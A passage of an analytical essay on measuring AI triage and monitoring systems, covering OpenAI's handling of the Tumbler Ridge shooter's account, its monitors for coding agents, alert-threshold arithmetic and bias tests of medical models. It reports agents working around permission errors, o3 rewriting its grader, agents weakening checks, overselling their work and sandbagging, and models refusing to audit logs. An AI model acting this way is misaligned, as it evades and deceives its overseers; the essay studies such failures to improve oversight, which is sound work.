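The example desk has a containment rate of 96 percent, which counts all 480 misses as contained. Escalating every one of them would lower the rate to 95.5 percent, so a manager with a containment target would see a perfect AI as slightly worse than the present one. If the target were 97 percent, the layer would have to close another 1,000 of the 4,000 cases it now escalates. If those were picked at random, about 400 would be serious. A good classifier would close fewer serious cases, but the target would still create pressure to close doubtful ones.

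A firm can fix the measure by splitting contained cases into those where the customer confirmed the answer, those where the customer left without confirming, and those the system ended. It should also check whether the same customer returned through any channel within a week or two. Many customers who leave without confirming are satisfied, so counting them all as failures would also be wrong. The accurate label for these cases is "unknown" until someone asks the customers or reads a sample of their chats.

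### Tumbler Ridge

The list also applies to systems that scan people's conversations for danger, where the person at risk is usually not the user. The most serious known case is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

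OpenAI had seen some of her conversations with ChatGPT eight months earlier. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that she described gun violence scenarios to the chatbot over several days in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. A spokesperson described the threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

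Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it failed to catch her. The company found the second account only after her name became public.

The first three rows of the list offer little protection in a case like this, because nobody in the town could complain about conversations they could not see. The AI layer correctly escalated the first account, and the case then ended at the last row, with a human decision. On the second account, the case never reached a person. O'Leary does not explain whether the system that looks for violent content also missed the later conversations or flagged them without anyone connecting them to the banned user. An audit of the AI alone would have found at most the second loss, and would have marked the first account as a correct escalation.

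OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current process in more detail. Automated tools flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. The staff may dismiss it, give it low priority, ban the user or escalate it. A limited number of cases then get an in-depth investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. A flagged case therefore goes through at least three human decisions before referral, and it can drop out at any of them. Users can appeal a ban, but nobody can appeal a decision not to call the police, because the people in danger don't know about it.

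### Disputed decisions and later changes

What happened at the human stage is disputed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police and that management decided against it. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the first seven lawsuits in April, alleges that a specialised safety team found a credible and specific threat to real people. According to the complaints, the team urged OpenAI's leadership to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and the leadership overruled the team.

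Thirty more complaints followed in September. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overrode the recommendation (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision and said that public relations played no role. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether investigators recommended a referral.

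By mid-November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, including one from the provincial government, and had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

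On 3 December the judge ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs can show what reviewers could read, but not who recommended what, or why. For that, OpenAI would need the record described in the last row of the table, which includes each reviewer's recommendation, the final decision and the name of whoever made it. With it, an outside auditor could settle much of the factual dispute in an afternoon.

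OpenAI has since changed its rules. O'Leary says that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. She writes that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

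In a letter sent 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI began refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", and so before the attack. She does not say when the looser criteria took effect. If they were in force before February, applying them to recent bans might have brought the account back to a reviewer. An organisation that loosens a rule should apply the new version to cases it closed under the old one, because otherwise the change helps only people whose cases arrive later.

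OpenAI's decision not to refer the case to police left them without the chance to look into it. A referral might not have prevented the shooting. Police might have visited and found no grounds to act, or the shooter might have waited.

### Two hundred referrals and no denominator

One known miss shows only that OpenAI's recall was below 100 percent. The company's main published figure on the subject adds little. On 30 October 2026 it said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement did not include the number of users or conversations, the countries, any arrests or charges, or a total for any earlier quarter.

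Whether 200 referrals is high or low depends on how many accounts deserved one. If 250 accounts deserved a referral that quarter and all 200 referrals were correct, OpenAI's recall was 80 percent. If 5,000 deserved one, recall was at most 4 percent. Precision can't be calculated from the figure either, because it does not separate real threats from false alarms. A rise to 400 next quarter would also be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT might have gained users, more of them might have become violent, the detection system might have improved, or OpenAI might have lowered its threshold.

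OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the police referrals. This ratio doesn't show how much more common child abuse material is than violent threats, because an illegal image is evidence in itself, whereas a referral for violence depends on a prediction about what someone will do. The page also lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments for those six months. These requests and the police referrals cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of danger, but the counts suggest that the police rely largely on OpenAI to contact them.

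Given the process it describes, OpenAI could publish more useful numbers, such as how many conversations its tools flagged, how many of those conversations reviewers dismissed, investigated or recommended for referral, and how often the final decision differed from the recommendation. Readers could at least see where cases leave the process, although estimating the number of misses would still require people to reread a sample of the dismissed conversations.

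OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 (see also Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). According to Rijo, the company has not committed to any particular metrics for it.

### The privacy cost of reporting more

Responding to Tumbler Ridge with a much lower threshold for calling the police would intrude on users' privacy. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and people write violent fiction, vent about a boss, or describe frightening thoughts because they want help. A rule loose enough to catch every future attacker would also send the police to many people who meant no harm, and more staff would have to read private conversations.

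A referral can have severe consequences long before a court rules on the case. OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence of its referrals' value, and one concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Investigators allege that he spent two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to murder his son, who is eight, and assault the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo writes that the man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received only what he typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, a woman in Florida faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about her violent ideas.

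Both cases show how a false alarm could harm an innocent user. They don't show that the company was wrong to refer them, and either referral may have saved a life. The Brazilian lawyer's complaint also matters for audits, because a reviewer or police officer who sees only half of a conversation cannot tell whether the chatbot or the user suggested an idea.

Wider reporting could also defeat its own purpose. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop confiding in it. ChatGPT would then have no chance to calm them or direct them to help, and the detection system would have nothing to flag. Those cases would drop out at the third row of the list, where nobody can count them without a survey.

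The privacy argument is weaker for the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025, because staff had already read the conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban. Telling the police is a bigger intrusion than reading, but the decision concerned one account and required no new surveillance of other users. How far this reasoning extends depends on how many banned accounts were similar, a number OpenAI has not published. Referring all of them would have been easy to defend if there were a dozen, but if there were tens of thousands, most of those users would probably never have hurt anyone.

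OpenAI might have caught the second account without lowering the threshold for referrals, by recognising a banned user who had come back. That would also intrude on privacy, since the company would have to compare identifying details of new users with those of people it has banned.

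## Setting alert thresholds and human review capacity

When an AI agent exceeds its permissions, there is often nobody to complain. OpenAI uses models to read users' reactions for signs of failures the users didn't notice, but there are no such reactions when an agent works alone. An automated monitor therefore has to detect the problem. People review the alerts it raises, so the alert threshold determines their workload.

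### OpenAI's monitor in March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole exchange, including the agent's actions and written reasoning, and looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules. It then assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people.

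In five months the monitor read tens of millions of records. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff had provoked the agents as a test. That is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read carefully. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare conduct such as coherent scheming. Some alerts led to fixes. In one case, an agent met an "access is denied" error and tried to get around it before eventually complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and reworded them. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop.

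These figures don't measure how much the monitor missed. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure the false-negative rate on real traffic, which is the share of serious cases that the monitor fails to flag. Zero alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor failed to detect scheming.

OpenAI offers some indirect evidence. Its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, as well as others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but the misbehaviour that employees notice is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The monitor also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several respects.

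*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an incident in July 2026 and three weeks of outside testing showed that some agent activity went unmonitored. OpenAI put the share of traffic outside the monitor's coverage at less than 0.1 percent.

### The layers of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a longer chain of four automated layers followed by a human response. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Layer 1 is a model that reviews the record, much as in March. Layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and Layer 3 is a further automated investigation.

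This order saves money because a probe adds little to the cost of running a model, so a company can apply it to nearly everything, while an agent that investigates a case costs far more and should be used on only a small share of the traffic. But every layer has to escalate a serious case before it reaches a person, and any layer can miss it.

To guard against such losses, OpenAI also sends a random 5 percent of unflagged activity to the next AI layer, so some records that an earlier layer wrongly passed as harmless will get a closer look. How much this sample reveals about missed cases depends on how rare they are.

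### Ten million records, a hundred of them serious

Suppose a monitor that most people would consider very good reads ten million agent records, of which 100 are serious. It flags 95 percent of the serious records (its recall) and 0.1 percent of the others (its false-alarm rate).

The monitor flags 95 of the 100 serious records and, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore face about 10,095 alerts, and precision is 0.9 percent. If they have time to read 1,000 alerts and pick them at random, they will find about nine serious cases (1,000 × 95 / 10,095). The process as a whole then has a recall of about 9 percent, even though the monitor's recall is 95 percent.

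When reviewers cannot read the whole queue, the number of serious cases they find depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Raising the monitor's recall to 100 percent would add five serious cases to the queue, but reviewers would find only half a case more on average. Halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double the number they find, to about 19.

Suppose the organisation adds a second AI layer that reads only the alerts. It keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and 5 percent of the false ones.

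| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second layer |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms in the queue | 95 | 85.5 |
| False alarms in the queue | 10,000 | 500 |
| Alerts to read | 10,095 | 586 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Serious cases reached with 1,000 reviews | 9 | 85.5 |

Overall recall before human review falls from 95 to 85.5 percent, but reviewers see nine times as many serious cases because they can now read the whole queue. They also have capacity for about 400 more reviews, some of which they could use to check records that the AI dismissed.

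The organisation has to measure the 90 and 5 percent rates on records that the monitor flagged. A model may easily clear 95 percent of ordinary harmless records, but the 10,000 false alarms are the harmless records that looked most suspicious, and the second model will probably flag many of them too. If it let 20 percent of the false alarms through, the queue would hold about 2,086 alerts, and 1,000 random reviews would reach 41 serious cases, which is still much better than the nine they would reach without the second model.

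### When one AI checks another

OpenAI's random 5 percent sample looks like an audit of the records that a layer passed. In the example, the monitor leaves 9,989,905 records unflagged, five of them serious. A random 5 percent sample of these is about 499,500 records and will contain 0.25 serious cases on average. The chance that it will contain none is 77 percent (0.95⁵).

If the next AI layer also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it will still flag about 500 records in the sample. An analyst who treated these flags as correct would multiply by 20 to estimate the total and report about 10,000 misses, when the true number is five.

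The sample can also undercount misses. If the same bad excuse misleads both models, both will pass the record and the sample will show no miss. A sample judged by another AI therefore measures how often the two models disagree, rather than how many misses people would find. People could review the 500 disagreements and discard the false alarms, but to find errors that both models share, they would have to judge a random sample that includes records both models passed.

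The disagreement rate is still worth tracking. A sudden jump after the company deploys a new agent could mean the probes don't work on that agent, and the company would learn this without waiting for an incident.

Shared errors are a practical worry. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A swarm of OpenAI agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents that did much of the reading. It warned that its methods would not have worked if these readers had been deceptive, and that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript "uncritically". A second layer with this habit would tend to dismiss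 true alarms when the agent had explained itself well.

### Choosing a threshold

An organisation can start by treating a record as worth reading if p × B > c, where p is the probability that the record is serious, B is the harm that catching a serious case would prevent, and c is the cost of a review. The threshold is therefore p = c / B. If a review costs $25 and catching a serious case prevents $50,000 of damage, people should read any record with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being serious.

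By that standard, the queue of 10,095 alerts is well worth reading. About 1 in 106 is serious, so an average review costs $25 and prevents about $470 of damage. That average may not hold for the alerts just above the threshold, which are the weakest. Before hiring people to read the whole queue, the organisation should check what share of those alerts are serious. It should also check that the scores work as probabilities, so that about 1 in 100 records with a score of 1 percent is serious.

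Teams often have to set a stricter threshold than cost alone would require because they have too few reviewers. Reviewers with time for 1,000 alerts should start with the highest scores and work down, which is the same as raising the threshold until 1,000 alerts remain. To keep all 95 true alarms among those 1,000, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 percent, an eleventh of its present rate. Few monitors distinguish true alarms from false ones that well, so a stricter threshold will usually miss some of the 95.

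But a company can hire more reviewers. At 15 minutes each, 10,095 reviews take about 2,500 hours, or a month's work for 16 people, which a large AI company can afford. It could not afford to have people read transcripts as long as those METR faced from start to finish, so reviewers of long records need the monitor to flag the suspicious passage. They then depend on it to pick the right passage as well as the right record.

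One threshold will rarely suit every kind of danger. Catching an agent that is deleting customer data prevents far more harm than catching one that skipped a formatting check, so B is larger and the threshold should be lower. Severity levels like OpenAI's allow a separate threshold for each level. The right threshold also depends on when the review happens. The March monitor read sessions after they ended, so a false alarm took up only a reviewer's time. Tarre notes that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. Such checks would raise c, because a false alarm would also delay legitimate work, but they would also raise B, because a true alarm would prevent the harm altogether.

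A threshold also needs regular retesting. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A monitor with 95 percent recall on this year's agents may have lower recall on next year's, which could reduce the number of alerts.

### How well AI auditors detect misbehaviour

Hall and Thompson tested current models in this role. They used a METR collection of logs from leading models working on benchmark tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of these logs in October 2025 for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson had five AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8, judge the logs, and compared their verdicts with the human labels.

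At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, and about 80 percent of sandbagging, in which an agent hides its capabilities. Some of the reward hacking was blatant. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, rewrote its grading function to pass every answer, and its reasoning described the change. The sandbagging figure is a less reliable guide to real use because researchers typically made those examples by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. An agent that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

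Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to judge the logs at all. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. A company that uses such a model as a monitor has to count refusals as unread records, because a system that treats a missing verdict as a pass would close them all.

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is fifty times the rate in the worked example. On ten million records it would produce about 500,000 false alarms, more than 5,000 for each serious case caught. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a much lower ratio for the study, 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If that ratio also assumes a 5 percent false-alarm rate, then 3 or 4 percent of the logs must have contained misbehaviour, about 3,000 times the share of serious records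 in the example. That difference would explain the lower ratio even if the auditors were no more accurate.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An analyst can correct such an estimate for the auditor's known errors:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

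If an auditor with a recall of 98 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent flags 8 percent of logs, the true share of logs with misbehaviour is (8 − 5) / (98 − 5), or about 3.2 percent. This correction works when misbehaviour is fairly common. If only one log in 100,000 contained serious misbehaviour, the same auditor would flag 5.001 percent of logs, and nobody knows an auditor's false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell that from 5 percent. So the conclusion about prevalence probably does not extend to rare and catastrophic conduct, the kind that matters most to the people who set thresholds.

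### Misbehaviour rates in ordinary coding sessions

An alert threshold depends on the base rate, and few organisations have published base rates for agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the study. In this study, overselling means the agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was. Monitor evasion means the agent weakened a check on its work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

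| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

An AI judge produced these figures too. The researchers had Claude Fable draft a scoring guide, rewrote parts of it by hand and ran it on 100 random sessions. They checked cases the judge rated severe and compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves. Another model then argued against each severe verdict. Most of this effort went into removing false alarms, so the severe cases are probably real, but the judge may well have missed others.

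A longer version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives reasons to expect this. The judge had trouble with lies by omission, such as an agent calling its work ready without having run a required review, because it had to check the entire transcript to confirm that a step was missing. The transcripts also did not always show how much a skipped test mattered, and the researchers called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove that it was.

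The gap between the two columns matters more for setting thresholds than any single figure. The study didn't assign agents to users at random, so it can't show why Transluce's sessions were so much cleaner. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. Sessions with no required checks cannot contain evasion. A company that used the 1.9 percent figure to plan its review team could be wrong by a factor of twenty or more in either direction.

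The base rate also changes the kind of problem reviewers face. The table below shows results for the example monitor (95 percent recall, 0.1 percent false-alarm rate) on ten million records at three base rates.

| Serious records | True alarms | False alarms | Serious cases found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 487 |
| 1.9 in 100 | 180,500 | 9,810 | 948 |

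At the highest rate, nearly every alert is real, but the reviewers leave about 179,500 real ones unread. Grouping similar alerts and fixing their common cause would help them more than a better classifier, which would make little difference. OpenAI did this when it reworded the instructions that had led its agents to work around restrictions.

### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

An overloaded reviewer can fail by leaving cases unread or by judging them carelessly. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) separates these two failures in a simulation of disaster triage, where AI agents decided which patients got a scarce hospital bed. Patients came in pairs that were identical except for one attribute, such as nationality or religion, so a decision was biased if one of the pair fared better. In the main set-up, four agents assessed patients, three allocated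 beds and two audited the decisions. The auditors could review only one decision per time step in half the runs and had practically no limit in the rest.

| | Ample capacity | Overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed | 100% | 65.6% |
| Bias caught among reviewed cases | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Biased outcomes that nobody flagged | 18.4% | 43.8% |

The overloaded auditors judged the cases they opened about as well as the others did, and the small difference in their favour is not statistically significant. Undetected bias more than doubled because they never opened a third of the cases. Multiplying the share of cases they opened by their detection rate on those cases (0.656 × 0.857) shows that they caught 56.2 percent of biased outcomes and missed the 43.8 percent in the table.

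Arslan then reran the overloaded cases with a different queue. The auditors started with denials and with decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute, instead of taking decisions in order of arrival. Coverage rose to 91.7 percent with no extra capacity. The share of bias caught also rose, from 56.2 to 79.2 percent, but with so few cases this could have been chance (p = 0.092).

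The results rest on one fairly old model, GPT-4o-mini, and the runs with separate auditors included only 70 biased pairs. A bigger doubt is whether the results apply to people, because the auditors were language models, which don't get tired or rush to clear a backlog. Arslan had expected judgement to get worse under load because accounting research suggested that it does in human auditors. An organisation with an overloaded human team should therefore measure both how many alerts go unopened and how often reviewers misjudge the ones they open, by logging the unopened alerts and having rested colleagues rejudge some of the others.

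Sorting a queue by risk can also leave low-scoring cases permanently unread if higher-scoring ones keep arriving above them. A kind of harm that the risk score doesn't capture would then go unseen for as long as the team stayed busy. Setting aside a small part of each day's reviews for randomly chosen alerts limits this problem.

### How rarity changes what reviewers see

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers may fail to recognise serious cases even when they open them, which the arithmetic so far has not allowed for. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the trials contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of trials did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained professionals such as radiologists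 and airport screeners show the same effect, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

In the single-layer queue of the worked example, 0.9 percent of alerts are serious, which is close to Wolfe's rare condition. Suppose the organisation hires enough people to read all 10,095 alerts. If they miss 30 percent of the 95 serious ones, they will recognise 66 or 67. In the two-layer queue, 14.6 percent of alerts are serious, and reviewers would need to recognise only 78 percent of the 85.5 serious ones to match that number. A second layer that discards some serious alerts may therefore help people recognise more of them overall, even when there are enough reviewers to read every alert. These numbers are only suggestive, because reading an agent's log differs from looking for an object in a picture.

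Only one of seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried helped people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). Having two people search together and forcing people to slow down were among those that failed. The change that helped was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and tell people after each trial whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that adding known cancers to the workload as catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

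Planted cases can still measure how many serious alerts reviewers overlook, even if they don't make reviewers more alert. Shift length may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets on either 10 or 50 percent of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of alert reviewers, frequent breaks may help more than extra training.

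Rarity can also push judgement in the opposite direction. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to count milder examples. The shift occurred even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

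The two findings are compatible because they involve different tasks. Wolfe's participants had to detect whether an object was present, and they overlooked it. Levari's participants could plainly see each item and had to decide whether it was bad enough to count. A person who reviews a long agent log does both tasks, and so might overlook one destructive command in the middle while marking a slightly overconfident summary at the end as serious.

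Comparisons over time become unreliable when reviewers widen their idea of what counts as a problem. If agents improve but reviewers begin to rate lesser faults as "moderate", the number of moderate cases may stay level and hide the improvement. Management might also conclude that the alert threshold is as precise as ever. A team can check for this by mixing old records with settled verdicts into the review queue. If reviewers now rate records as moderate that were judged harmless last year, their standard has changed.

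The rest of the caseload affects judgement too. The sociologist Robert Emerson argued in *Holistic Effects in Social Control Decision-Making* (1983) that officials such as court and probation staff compare each case with the others they handle, and consider what else they will need their limited time and places for. A theft that seems serious in a quiet office may seem trivial in one that mostly handles violent crime.

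When reviewers see only the records an AI escalates, the alert threshold can affect how they judge each one. A stricter threshold leaves them with worse cases on average, so a borderline record that would once have stood out may now look mild. If they dismiss it, it counts as another false alarm and adds to the pressure for a stricter threshold. A looser threshold could have the opposite effect and make moderately bad records look alarming among thousands of harmless ones. An organisation can measure this effect by adding the same records to the queues of teams with different caseloads and comparing their verdicts.

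## Testing whose problems are passed on and how they are reworded

Recall for a whole caseload can hide large differences between groups of people in it. The example desk escalates 77 percent of its serious cases overall, but the rate differs between customers who write fluently and those who don't, some of whom may be writing in a second language.

| | Serious cases | Escalated | Closed | Recall |
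|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writers | 1,400 | 1,200 | 200 | 86% |
| Other writers | 680 | 400 | 280 | 59% |
| All | 2,080 | 1,600 | 480 | 77% |

The less fluent writers submit 33 percent of the serious cases but account for 58 percent of the misses. If the layer escalated their serious cases at the same rate as those of fluent writers, it would escalate about 583 of them, 183 more than it does now.

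The reviewers would probably not notice the gap. In the queue they read, less fluent writers account for only 25 percent of serious cases (400 / 1,600), so the group seems to have fewer serious problems than it does. A firm that retrains its AI on reviewers' verdicts could widen the gap, because the training data would contain few serious cases in hesitant or broken English.

A tester can't tell from a gap in recall alone what caused it. Less fluent customers may have different problems, such as blocked transfers to relatives abroad, that the layer handles badly no matter who describes them. Comparing the share of each group's contacts that the layer escalates is even less informative, because one group may ask more routine questions. To find the cause, a tester has to change the wording and keep the facts the same. Medical researchers have run most of the published tests of this kind.

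### What a layer may respond to instead of need

A triage layer works from text, which is an imperfect guide to how badly someone needs help. A customer who writes "sorry to bother you, my pension hasn't come" may be in more trouble than one who threatens to sue over a late refund, but a layer that responds to confidence, anger or legal vocabulary will prioritise the second.

Layers also tend to miss problems their designers didn't expect. A new kind of fraud has no category, so the classifier puts it in the nearest one, perhaps "card not working", and sends the standard reply. A firm can check for this by writing test cases that fit none of its categories and counting how many reach a person. It can also remove an existing category and see where the layer sends the cases that belonged to it.

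Small harms to many people are harder to catch, because a layer that judges each case separately can decide every case correctly and still miss the larger problem. Suppose a billing error takes $4 from each of 50,000 phone customers, and 300 of them complain. If a review costs $25, no single complaint justifies one. The layer closes all 300, and the company keeps $200,000 that a single review could have returned to customers. So the layer needs a second rule that groups similar cases, including closed ones, and escalates a group when it grows quickly or when the total harm could be large.

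### The same symptoms in different words

Gourabathina and colleagues tested how wording affects medical advice in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They altered each of just over 200 patient messages in nine ways without changing the symptoms. Some messages came from an online health forum, and the others were about cancer patients and generated by GPT-4. Four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine, answered each version three times. One of the four, Llama-3-8B, also classified all the answers by whether the advice was to manage at home, see a clinician or get a test.

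Language models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway. The table shows the remaining changes in the advice on managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice moved towards less care | Moved wrongly towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, emotional language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
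| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Hesitant and emotional language pushed the advice towards less care overall, while typing errors made it less stable but did not clearly push it in that direction. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a tester who compared only accuracy would have missed the shift towards less care. Gourabathina and colleagues warn against expecting any particular rewording to have the same effect every time. Also, an AI wrote the hesitant and emotional versions, and clinicians' verdicts were available for only 60 to 80 percent of the messages.

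*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same research group, added physicians for comparison. It collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and about 226,000 responses from five models. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict on 91.7 percent of the original cases, slightly above the physicians' own average of 90.5 percent. Emotional language lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points.

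Some rewordings might have accidentally changed the medical content of a case, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13, while MedGemma-27B, the least accurate model on the originals, lost only 1.3. The physicians gained 0.8 points, but this comparison is biased in their favor because it includes only cases where their majority verdict was stable.

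These models were more likely than the physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and rewording often made this worse. In the 2025 study, rewording mostly reduced the care recommended. The two studies used different models and measures, and none of the models is current, so it isn't safe to assume either effect in a new layer. A tester should count changes in both directions, since needless escalations fill the reviewers' queue.

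### The same case with a different patient

Omar and colleagues (2025) varied the patients' backgrounds rather than the wording of the cases. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The models recommended scans more often for patients labelled as high-income. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that they more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for unnecessary urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. For some groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the cases warranted, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*.

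So bias can take the form of too much escalation. A layer may send more of one group's cases to a person, but to the wrong person. A homeless man with a broken wrist doesn't get the care he needs if the layer sends him to a psychiatrist. An auditor should check both whether the layer escalates a case and where it sends it.

Results from later tests differ. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) reports results from the same benchmark on OpenEvidence, an AI tool that draws on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily. The tool's recommendations for triage, tests and treatment were consistent across 20 patient labels, but its recommendations for mental health screening were not. It recommended screening in 78 to 87 percent of responses about homeless patients and 47 percent of responses about Black transgender women, compared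 with 9 percent when the case gave no identity.

In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. Across twelve models and about two million responses, Black transgender women with dizziness received fewer mental health referrals. The direction of a bias can therefore depend on the complaint and the models, so a supplier's fairness test on one kind of case is weak evidence about another.

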